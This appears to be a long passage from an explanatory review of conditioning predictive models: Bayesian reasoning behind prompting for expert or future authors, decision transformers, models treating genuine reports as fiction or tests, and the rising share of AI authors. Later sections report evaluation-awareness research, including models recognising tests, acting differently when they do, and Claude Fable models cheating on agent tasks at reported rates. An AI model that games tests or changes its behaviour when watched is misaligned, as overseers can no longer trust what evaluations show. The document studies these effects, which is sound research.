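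Users of language models often write prompts such as "Act as if you were a world-class programmer", which Jiao and colleagues cite as an example of the same practice in words. Jiao and colleagues studied chess instead because skill and relevant knowledge are hard to measure in language. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) comes closer to ordinary prompting. It adds a text encoder to an existing chess network, so that a user can describe a player's rating, title or strength in plain English. The resulting play varied continuously with the rating in the prompt. However, the main measure of success was how well the model predicted human moves, which counts a good imitation of a weak player as much as one of a strong player. The paper therefore gives good evidence that a prompt can control the model's skill, but this doesn't show that the model can exceed the skill described.

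The chess results suggest that naming an expert could help a lot with a base model that would otherwise continue a question like an average forum user. It could help less with an assistant whose post-training already favors accurate answers, so a null result there would not be surprising. A prestigious name doesn't always work on a base model either. For example, the "ARC Technical Report" label did not seem to work on davinci.

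### Asking for a score

One can also condition a model on a desired result instead of a skill level. Chen, Lu and colleagues did this for games and simulated robots in *Decision Transformer* (2021). They wrote each recording of an earlier attempt as a sequence that repeats three items: the score still to be earned, the current situation, and the action taken. They then trained the model to predict the actions. To use it, one specifies a desired score, and the model predicts an action. A program subtracts whatever that action earned from the desired score, and the model predicts the next action with the remaining score as its new target.

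This is conditioning in the sense used throughout. For an action *a*, a situation *s* and a target score *R*, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a \mid s, R) = P(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this reweighting as favoring actions that led to the target over those that did not.

Conditioning on success can greatly improve on the average of the data. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random actions succeed 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the model succeeded 95% of the time when conditioned on success. But a model that simply imitated the successful attempts did equally well. Conditioning had selected good attempts that were already in the data.

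Chen and colleagues found that the scores they requested and the scores the model achieved were highly correlated across their tasks. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, they could also request more than the best score in the training data, which they took as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the model played Seaquest poorly, scoring 2.5 in their main comparison on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional player gets 100. Extrapolating from poor play is probably easier than extrapolating beyond the best play there is.

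If no attempt ever reached the target, both parts of the fraction are zero and the formula is undefined. A trained network still produces an action by extending whatever pattern it learned from lower targets, so the result depends on how it generalizes. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) reports that users generally set the starting target above the highest score that is theoretically possible, to push the model toward better attempts. This can work, even though the model can't reach the target.

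A score for a whole attempt also doesn't show which part was good. Suppose one recorded route earns 5 points before a bridge and 1 after it, and another earns 1 before and 5 after. The better first half and the better second half would together earn 10, but both routes are labeled 6 at the start, so nothing in the data connects a target of 10 with the better first half. Combining pieces of different attempts is called stitching, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists it as the central limitation of decision transformers. Good research often needs stitching too, such as when one team's idea is carried out with another team's care. A model that has only a label for each paper's overall success may not learn which parts of different papers to combine.

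### Selecting luck instead of skill

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that conditioning on success can fail even when the data contain many successes. In their gambling example, an agent chooses among three actions, each of which was chosen a third of the time in the recorded data. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1, so conditioning on a score of 1 rules it out.

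Among the attempts that scored 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble and won. A model conditioned on a score of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average result is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The user asked for a score of 1, which was available with certainty, and got less than 0. More data won't help, because the model's probabilities are already correct. A third of the people who scored 1 did gamble. The model predicts their choices given that they won, but a new gamble has its usual odds.

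Raising the target can make this worse. In a hypothetical variation, a careful method always scores 10 points, while a reckless one scores 100 once in a thousand tries and otherwise nothing. The model always picks the careful method when the target is 10 and the reckless one when the target is 100, even though the reckless method averages a tenth of a point, a hundredth of what the careful method scores.

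Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this type reliably achieves a target only if conditioning on the target leaves the odds of the environment's random events unchanged. They therefore sort attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help predict those events. They label each attempt with its group's average score, and the user asks for an average instead of a single result. In the gambling example, grouping attempts by action would give the safe action a label of 1 and the gamble −2.5, so a model asked for 1 would always choose the safe action.

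Another test used a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle with an element of chance. A model conditioned on winning won only about 60% of the time, and giving it twenty times as much data made no difference. The version with averaged labels won about 80%.

How much luck matters depends on what the user wants from the text. If a condition guarantees that a finished proof is correct, it doesn't matter whether its author was lucky. Luck is a problem when a user conditions on past success to get new work. For example, a prompt might introduce an economist who predicted the exact month of a crash. Careful economists seldom name a month, so the condition selects for people who make many bold guesses, and the continuation will probably contain another one. A long record of successes is better evidence, because luck rarely produces one. Jermyn's 47 solved problems would be very hard to explain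 by luck, but there could be other explanations.

### Predicting years of research

People do better work when they have more time, and groups build on their own earlier results. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want a model to predict long serial research, in which each step depends on the ones before. They offer an argument for this but no experiment.

A major difficulty is that the model would have to reach the result without doing all the work. Researchers take a year partly because the intermediate steps are necessary, and a predictor can't write down the right conclusion if it has no way to compute it. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model can solve harder tasks when it writes out its reasoning, which gives it more computation than a single pass through the network. The experiments above support this on a small scale. Writing down one intermediate fact nearly doubled the accuracy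 on two-step questions, and searching ahead made Allie much stronger than a high label did. These results are better evidence for letting a model work through the steps than for expecting a title and a date to replace them.

Errors can also build up over a long chain of steps. If each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of being right and nobody corrects anything, all of them are right less than 1% of the time. This figure is too pessimistic for a good model, because real researchers check their work and an accurate prediction of their work would include that. But the checking has to be of high quality, and it isn't enough for the text to mention that checking was done.

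Experiments raise a separate problem. If the predicted text reports a drug trial, the model has to make up a plausible result from what it already knows. The paper may look excellent but report a cure rate that nobody has measured. This is much less of a problem in mathematics, because readers can check a proof from the text alone. So the approach should work better for research that is mainly reasoning than for research that depends on new observations.

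### The capability elicitation frontier

These methods can change whom the model predicts, but they can't add ability that the model lacks. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *capability elicitation frontier* for the point where a request calls for the most the model can do. Asking for less leaves ability unused, while asking for more, they argue, raises the probability that the predicted author is an AI but doesn't improve the quality of the output.

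The invented example with two sources of text shows the risk of asking for better work than a model can produce. The rare second source had a share of 38% when the request was for quality above 3, and 94% when it was for quality above 4. If the model can't write anything better than 3, whichever source it is predicting, the stricter request yields text of the same quality that is much more likely to be an attempt to imitate the second source. Hubinger and colleagues accept that overly ambitious requests will often bring out a model's best work, but they argue that a more modest request would have done the same at less risk. They therefore think it is a bad idea to ask for "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" before a model can produce one.

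They propose finding the frontier by writing a list of conditions that become less and less likely, measuring the quality of the output for each, and stopping when quality no longer improves. A list might start with a paper by a competent graduate student, go on to one by a leading research group, and end with one by the same group after five more years of work. The steps should be small, because one finds the frontier only by going a step past it.

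A flat stretch doesn't always mean that the model has reached its limit. The model may have treated the new condition as a false claim, or the condition may have selected for luck rather than skill. The test finds the best that one kind of condition can bring out, and another method may get more from the model. Allie, for example, reached only 2260 against strong players without search, but the same network played at 2528 with search. The test also needs a reliable measure of quality. Chess has one, but a reader who can't do the work may not be able to tell whether the tenth paper on the list is better than the ninth.

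There is also an upper limit on how much capability one can safely ask for. Hubinger and colleagues expect weak models to be safe under any request, because they have no dangerous abilities to bring out. For stronger models, they put the limit no higher than what a conceivable group of humans could do. If careful conditioning fails even below that limit, their fallback is to ask only for what a human would be likely to produce.

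The stopping rule can't locate this edge, because quality may keep rising as the likely author changes. In the two-source example, nearly all texts above 4 come from the second source, and they are better than texts above 3, provided the model can write them.

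## Fiction, forgery and test prompts as the likeliest explanation

The rare source in the two-source example could write the excellent text the user wanted, but most people who write an astonishing title can't write the work it describes. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be the title in a serious prompt or in an April Fools' post on a forum. If the model predicts that the title belongs to a joke, it continues with a joke. They class this as a minor challenge because a parody is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though it is useless to someone who wanted research.

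### Who writes a text dated 2050?

A model whose training data end in 2026 may have been trained on thousands of documents headed "2050", all written by people in 2026 or earlier. They are short stories, business scenarios, climate projections, jokes and documents with mistyped dates. If the model has learned how such documents continue, it will continue a new document headed "2050" in the same way.

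A real forecast would predict what somebody in 2050 will write, whereas an imitation is what somebody today would write under that date. Somebody writing in 2026 has to explain the events of the 2040s to readers who haven't lived through them, but an author in 2050 would mention them in passing. More importantly, the author in 2026 has only the ideas of 2026, so a user who hoped for another 24 years of research would get a present-day guess about it.

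Which of the two a model produces depends on how much probability it gives to its data including text from the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain heading dated 2050 is 10,000 times as common in text collected in 2050 as in text collected up to 2026. If the model starts with a 1% probability that the text comes from the later collection, the heading raises this to 99%. A starting probability of one in a million rises only to 1%. If the model has learned a strict end date and starts at zero, no heading can raise the probability.

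Hubinger and colleagues give some reasons why the starting probability might not be zero. Training texts come from many dates, so later ones could plausibly follow, and developers sometimes continue training a model on newer data. The training data also has no sharp end date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, found several partial cutoffs within a single model, and gaps of months to years between developers' declared cutoffs and those found by testing. This uncertainty could make a text from next year plausible, but hardly one from 2050. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of their time mostly predicted an alternative present.

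A future date is still an easier condition than some others. Because training texts vary in date, a model can learn how forum posts changed from year to year and extend the trend. No training text comes from a world where humanity banned AI research two thousand years ago, as in Jermyn's textbook request. Everything in the data about such a world was written in ours, so the nearest pattern to follow is fiction. A model that understood people and institutions very well might work out what people in that world would write, but its training would not have rewarded it for doing so when a text was labeled as coming from there.

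If a model predicts only alternative versions of the present, its user can get only work that somebody could plausibly produce now, even if the model is capable of more. Hubinger and colleagues think developers could get the model to predict the future instead, for instance by labeling the training data with dates. They don't conclude that this is better, since the future may contain more dangerous authors.

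### Experiments with dates

In 2022, Hubinger and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, with mixed results. They asked one version, text-davinci-002, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an excerpt with an earlier date but rejected the same excerpt when it was dated after 2022, even if nothing else in the text indicated the year. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It accepted an article about Democratic success in the midterms when the date was in an odd-numbered year, which has no midterms, and one about snow in New York in July. When asked for text from the future, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for its own present. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

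In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the "today" effect more carefully than earlier work had. They gave models the words "In 1960 there" or "In 2040 there" and looked at the next verb. "Was" implies that the year is in the past, and "will" implies that it is in the future. The year in which the past tense stops being the more likely continuation therefore indicates the model's present. In 13 base models, this year was on average only ten months from the end of the training data.

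They then told post-trained models that it was some other year. One small model, which they had trained to use such a statement, named the stated year for 94.6% of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. It shifted its verb tenses to match the stated year for only 1.7% of them, and the point where it switched from past to future tense always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Among nine newer models from two other families, the best shifted its tenses to match for 53.3% of the target years, and each of the others did so for less than 40%.

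Stating a date can thus change the year that a model names without changing the point in time from which it writes. An imitation would likewise give the right date but be written from the wrong present. However, the test used only one sentence about the year and a three-word opening, and several pages of consistent text from 2050 would be a much stronger condition. Van Adrichem and colleagues also shifted the tenses by editing the models' weights directly, landing within six years of the target in all eight cases they tried, so the networks can represent another present even though a prompt often fails to set it.

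Newer models seem less easily misled by a date alone when judging who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026 and asked models whether a human or an AI wrote each one. The models' answers did not change. This result does not overturn the older one, because the test did not ask whether the documents were genuine, and 2026 was not the distant future for these models.

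Nobody can compare a predicted text from 2050 with the real one, but researchers can compare imitations of older writing with authentic texts. For *Chronologic* (2026), researchers had models imitate writing from an earlier period, sometimes by continuing an authentic passage, then trained a classifier to tell the imitations from real texts. The classifier was right 88% of the time. The researchers advise against giving this measure much weight, because fine-tuning improves a model's score fairly easily. The classifier also detects traits typical of language-model writing, which may have nothing to do with the period.

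### True reports that look invented

Deployed models are regularly given true reports of events that happened after their training. These reports are a natural experiment, because they really come from the model's future and the correct explanation for them is known.

Google's Gemini 3 often got this wrong. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model in November 2025, a day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model called them fabrications and accused him of trying to trick it. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a newsletter writer's similar experience. While editing nonfiction about recent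 events, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario".

The problem lasted for months. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, quotes the model's reasoning about ordinary questions. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini found news pages from 2026 and wrote that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded that its search results were almost certainly simulated and that somebody was testing how it handled future scenarios. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, its reasoning listed a wrongly set clock, a fictional setting and a request for predictions as possible explanations. The final answers were nearly always reasonable and showed little of this suspicion.

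These are selected conversations with one post-trained model, so they don't show how a base model would weigh the same explanations. But they do show that a model can mistake genuine documents for fiction, hoaxes or tests. A model is probably at least as likely to explain a document this way if a user wrote it to look like it came from 2050.

Other chatbots made the same mistake with surprising news. After the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked several of them about it. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) says that some gave wildly inaccurate answers, including "That didn't happen". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes a reply from Perplexity, an AI search service, that attributed such reports to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

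*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether language models could tell real bibliographic entries for scientific papers from fabricated ones. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged as fabricated 41.1% of the real papers in the main set, which were mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of the real papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of these newer papers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 12.0% and 7.3%.

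An unfamiliar title is some evidence of forgery if the paper is dated before the model's training cutoff, because the model has probably seen many of the real papers from that period. After the cutoff, real and forged titles are all unfamiliar, so the likelihood ratio should be close to one. Most of the models evidently did not adjust for this. The two Claude models may have done so, or they may have seen the newer papers in training, since their data ended later. Kim and colleagues could not fully separate these possibilities. Reminding models of their cutoff reduced the false alarms, but mostly because the models then declined to give a verdict.

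### Continuing the prompt

When a user requests a paper from 2050 by typing its opening into a model, the most accurate explanation of that text is that it is a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor could also infer this, because the web contains many examples of prompts and their outputs. If the text describes very unlikely events, it may be more probable that someone wrote it to get a prediction than that the events happened.

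A predictor that treats the text as a prompt may continue the prompt instead of the paper. After a title, a name and a date, it might add instructions, such as a desired length and a list of topics. It might also treat the text as one entry in a published collection of prompts and write the next entry. Both would be accurate predictions. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this for commercial reasons, since a model that only extends its users' questions is of little use.

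One remedy is to make the condition indistinguishable from a real document. A second model could screen candidate texts and keep only those it classifies as real, or the user could attach dates and web addresses. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this can work on a capable predictor, because some facts are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Finding the primes is extremely hard, but anyone who has them can check them instantly by multiplying them.

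Suppose a user invents a news report from 2050 that prints the two factors. The user doesn't know the factors and has to make them up, so a model that multiplies them will detect that the report is false. The user could leave the factors out and let the model fill the gap with whatever is most plausible. But a report may look suspicious if it omits exactly the information a forger couldn't supply. The user may also miss some of these facts in a long document.

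The other remedy is a model that recognizes that the text is a prompt but still predicts what would have followed if it had been real. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but are quite uncertain whether training would produce it. The Gemini examples look somewhat similar, in that the model labeled true events as hypothetical and then usually answered as though they had happened. However, a model that treats the whole exercise as hypothetical may be more likely to include invented material.

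### Conditions that contradict known facts

A condition can also contain details that rule it out as a true report. Hubinger and colleagues describe a video that subtly violates the laws of physics. Since no camera could have recorded it, a predictor may treat it as part of an animated film and predict the next scene. A predictor may also treat a text as inauthentic if it gives an official the wrong title or has a researcher cite a paper before its publication.

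They suggest having another AI write more consistent conditions, but the predictor might then recognize that AI's work and continue it. The user can also avoid supplying the material, for example by conditioning on an image-recognition program having reported a dog instead of showing the predictor an invented picture of one. This leaves the picture unspecified, so the user can't get its details wrong.

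*When Models Know Better* reports a small test by one person, who gave Gemini academic-sounding requests based on phlogiston chemistry (an abandoned theory of burning), Aristotle's account of gravity, and a circle with four corners. The model went along with all three premises and made up technical terms and equations to support them. It answered direct questions correctly later in the same session and described its earlier output as "compliance with a counterfactual framework". Three prompts can't establish how common this is, but in these cases the fluent equations reflected the setting the model had inferred, and it could state the facts once that setting changed.

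The predicted person may also notice something odd. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a user who runs a company by having a model predict an interview with Bill Gates. If the interviewer keeps asking for decisions about the same company, the predicted Gates may conclude that he is in a simulation, and it isn't clear how he would then answer. They recommend conditions that would be plausible in the real world, so that the predicted people have no reason to suspect a simulation.

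### How often models recognize a test

AI developers have a similar problem when they test a model's behavior in invented situations. Research on these tests gives the best available measurements of how well models recognize constructed text.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models being tested and 333 of models in real use, then asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured how often a randomly chosen record of a test got a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

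The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted. Asking may also suggest the answer, and the real conversations came from public sources that may not match any company's traffic. Still, models seem to distinguish test prompts from real ones without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and the classifiers separated the two kinds of prompt with a score above 0.7 in all six.

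Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from hardly recognizing tests to nearly matching American models at it within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

A model can recognize a test without changing its behavior. Anthropic looked for internal signs that this recognition had influenced a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse. The model's text alone may not reveal the influence, since Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5 in June 2026 that such awareness is "not always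 verbalized".

The effect seems to depend on what the model believes the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the other. A tentative experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, is consistent with this. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, which also hints at the test's purpose, cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of attempts. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

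When someone requests a paper from 2050, it therefore matters what kind of test the model infers. It may invent a striking result if it infers a test of creative writing, or decline to write the paper if it infers a test of honesty, and neither response is a prediction of future research. These studies examined post-trained models, often while they carried out tasks, so they are better evidence of whether models can detect an artificial setting than of how a base model would continue an artificial prompt.

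### Confused Alice

An opening can be sincere and still be wrong. The overconfident speaker in Jermyn's interview, whom *Conditioning Generative Models* calls Confused Alice, believes what she says about herself. Even after ruling out fiction and fraud, a predictor has good reason to consider her, because the world contains far more people who overrate themselves than people who are the best in their field.

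Jermyn's remedy is to put evidence of ability into the prompt, starting with the 132 theorems and proofs. This helps to the extent that people who are good at mathematics are also good at alignment research. It can't show that Alice is much better than the best humans, because the user can only paste in proofs that humans have already found.

Another weakness of the proofs is that a student, a novelist or somebody writing a prompt could copy all 132 from a textbook. They are strong evidence against Confused Alice only if Alice produced them herself, and the only support for that is a statement in the prompt. Solutions to Jermyn's 47 open problems would be much better evidence, because nobody could copy them, but the prompt contains only a report of the solutions.

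Jermyn proposes that the user ask for some of those proofs. A Confused Alice will fail to supply them, as will a fictional Alice whose author never worked out the mathematics. But the proofs will also be wrong if the predicted Alice is as brilliant as described and the model can't do the mathematics, so a wrong proof doesn't show which Alice the model was predicting.

### Invented proofs, data and citations

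A novelist who writes about a great discovery only needs a text that looks like one. If the model is predicting such a writer, an accurate prediction doesn't require a valid proof, plausible measurements or real references. The output may even look better than honest work, because the experiments and proofs in such a story succeed.

The harm from fabrications depends on how easily a reader can find them. References are harder to check than formal proofs but easier than measurements, and even experts miss false ones. According to Kim and colleagues, the company GPTZero examined the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them.

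Automatic checking is of limited help. If 2% of references are fabricated, about five out of six warnings from the most precise independent checker in *HALLMARK* would be false alarms. A paper dated 2050 is even harder to check, because it should cite work from the 2030s and 2040s. None of that work exists yet, so looking up a citation can't show whether the model made a careful forecast or wrote down random names. Readers have to redo any argument that rests on those citations from the beginning.

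### How much corroboration helps

Hubinger and colleagues think that conditioning on more observations should solve the fiction problem in the long run. A joker would rarely go to the trouble of faking a lot of supporting evidence, so for the textbook, the user could add that the post was online on several days, that it did not appear on April 1, that other researchers published technical analyses of it, and that some of them signed statements confirming the solution.

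But somebody writing a prompt would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for every 10 genuine textbooks with this title there are 10,000 jokes and stories and one prompt. Each supporting detail appears in a quarter of the genuine texts, in one in 40 of the jokes and stories, and in half of the prompts, independently of the other details. The probabilities then change as follows:

| Supporting details | Genuine | Joke or story | Prompt |
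|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 87.7% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 35.7% | 35.7% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 37.0% | 3.7% | 59.3% |
| 6 | 13.5% | under 0.1% | 86.5% |

The first few details nearly rule out a joke. After the fourth, each new detail makes the genuine explanation less likely, because real documents seldom include so much evidence of their own authenticity. The number of details at which its probability peaks depends on the figures used, but there will be a peak whenever the details are more typical of prompts than of real texts. Assuming independence also overstates how strongly the details support the genuine explanation, since a hoaxer who has invented one endorsement can easily invent five more. Karpathy's articles and images had this problem. Each was evidence that the year was 2025, but a model that gave weight to the possibility of a trick could attribute them all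 to the same person.

Every detail is also another chance for a mistake. If each one has a 5% chance of containing an error the model can detect, a prompt with 20 details has a 64% chance of containing at least one such error. A single discrepancy can be enough for a model to judge something fake. When Kim and colleagues let models look up references in several databases, the models tended to call a paper fabricated if even one database had no record of it, although real papers are routinely missing from some databases.

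In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn advises the user to leave out as much as possible rather than add observations, because the model fills in the most probable details and each extra detail gives the simulated Alice another chance to notice something amiss. Jermyn was concerned with Alice's suspicions, but the reasoning applies to the predictor too. However, a very short prompt does nothing to rule out the April Fools' post. The most useful details are those that a joker would rarely include, that real documents of this kind normally contain, and that the user can get exactly right. The web address and an ordinary publication date probably qualify, but seven signed endorsements probably don't.

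## Other AI systems as the likeliest author

Once a user has ruled out jokers and forgers, the remaining candidates are authors capable of the work, and in a growing number of fields these include computer programs. By 2022, programs had replaced humans as the most likely source of an exceptional chess game. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other fields for two reasons. AI systems write a growing share of all text, which raises the prior probability that a given text has an AI author. Their work is also improving, so excellence becomes stronger evidence of an AI author.

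The earlier example with two bell curves shows how the forces combine. Suppose human texts have an average quality of 0 and AI texts a higher average of *m*, both with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems write a share *p* of all texts. A text of quality *s* is then equally likely to come from either source when

$$s = \frac{m}{2} + \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Above the crossover quality, an AI is more likely than a human to be the author. If AI texts make up 1% of the total and have an average quality of 1, the crossover is at 5.1, which almost no text reaches. Raising only the share to 25% lowers the crossover to 1.6, and raising only the average to 2 lowers it to 3.3. Making both changes lowers it to 1.5, so better AI work hardly moves the crossover once the share is large. Better AI work still matters a great deal for the most demanding requests. For a text of quality 5, with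 the share at 25%, raising the average from 1 to 2 increases the odds of an AI author from 30:1 to about 990:1.

### How much text AI systems write

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web where developers get much of their training text. One detector scored every page, and a second scored the English pages.

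Such detectors make many mistakes. On pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, the main detector still flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. On test sets of AI-written text, it caught about 72% of the English texts and 36% of the others. The researchers estimated the share together with these error rates and got a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for the share. However, many of the test texts came from 2023 models. If the detectors miss more of what newer models write, the true share is higher.

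The share of web pages that an AI worked on grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It also varies by language and web address. In August 2026 it was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .gov or .edu addresses. A web address is therefore evidence about the author, and going from a .gov to a .com address multiplies the odds that an AI worked on the page by nearly seven. But a predictor learns these frequencies from its training data, and the developers who filter that data may try to remove AI text.

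The share is higher in scientific papers, though much of it is editing. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, measured it with 379 words that became suddenly more common after the release of ChatGPT. One of them is "these". In December 2025 it appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 would have put it at 33%. If AI use explains the difference, the share of abstracts with AI help must be at least

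$$\frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 25\%$$

Dividing by 0.67 allows for AI-edited abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. Searching for any of a large set of such words gives a tighter bound. For whole papers in December 2025, the method gave 89%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

That figure may be too high. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) applied the same method to full astronomy papers, using neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect language models to favor. The result should have been close to zero, but it was 51%. Papers had become longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. Holzwarth and colleagues also tested random extracts of 255 words, which avoids this problem. They found signs of AI in 68% of the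 extracts from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. These figures are lower partly because testing an extract can't detect AI help elsewhere in the paper.

Saad and Ting counted marker words relative to each paper's length and calibrated the count on 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using AI. They estimate that 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 used AI, give or take 8 points, though the figure could be as high as 80% under other assumptions about how astronomers' vocabulary would have changed without AI. Their estimate for the first half of 2026 is 87%. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed any use, and nearly all disclosures mention only grammar, clarity or language editing. An astronomer who has a chatbot correct the grammar still supplies the measurements and the argument, so these percentages greatly overstate how often the research itself came from an AI,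 which is what matters to a user who wants new research.

Mathematicians' own statements are more direct evidence of who did the research. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures exclude undisclosed use. If papers with a substantial AI contribution were ten times as likely as others to settle a well-known open problem (an invented figure), they would make up 39% of the papers that settled one, compared with 6% of all papers.

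### Mathematical results of 2026

In some parts of mathematics, the author of an outstanding new result is now an AI. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an early case from May 2026, about how many pairs of dots in a pattern can be the same distance apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a regular grid was the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found less symmetric patterns with many more such pairs. On August 1, OpenAI announced results on ten other problems.

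The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed in October. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every assignment of values takes up to 2 to the power *n* steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes the hypothesis as the claim that the worst-case running time is exponential. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. The algorithm also counts the assignments that meet every condition. The proof is in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify.

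According to the paper's statement of origin, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, producing 14 million tokens with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper is on Hexagon, a mathematics repository without peer review, where it is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI had announced its own refutation, also by an internal AI system, on October 26, as Popular AI reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026).

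If someone came across a correct refutation that week, an AI would have been a good guess for who had found it. A predictor whose training data ended in 2022 would have had no basis for that guess and would have inferred a brilliant human author or, more probably, a mistake in the proof. The evidence for an AI author also depends on the result being new. Now that the algorithm is public, a text from 2027 that contains it could easily have a human author, such as a lecturer explaining it in a textbook.

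A human name on a result is weaker evidence that a human produced it than it used to be. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound concerning the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A predictor that saw only Sumner's name on that result might wrongly infer that he was a gifted mathematician.

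However, an AI author does not guarantee a correct result. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. According to MathHelm (2026), a forum that mathematicians founded to discuss such papers, no human had verified most of the manuscripts, and many of the results had no Lean proof. A predictor given only an impressive title from this collection should therefore assign a high probability to an AI author but a lower one to a correct proof. The forum's founders also found that the papers often departed from the conventions they knew, so a paper's style may indicate an AI author even when its quality doesn't.

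The same inference would often be wrong in other fields. *Q* (2026) finds large differences between fields in how much AI has accelerated discovery. It discusses optimization as a puzzle, because overall progress has not sped up much even though researchers reported in January 2026 that they had advanced the state of the art on all five optimization problems they attempted, with a simple model and very little computing. A predictor that treated every excellent paper like the 3-SAT paper would overestimate how often the author is an AI.

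### Do models infer an AI author?

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inference with a sample from GPT-3.5. Given the title "The future of AI", the model generated a bland essay about job losses and possible misuse. When they appended "This article was written by" to the end, the model added "an AI writer". They took this to mean that, by then, the model assigned most of the probability to an AI author.

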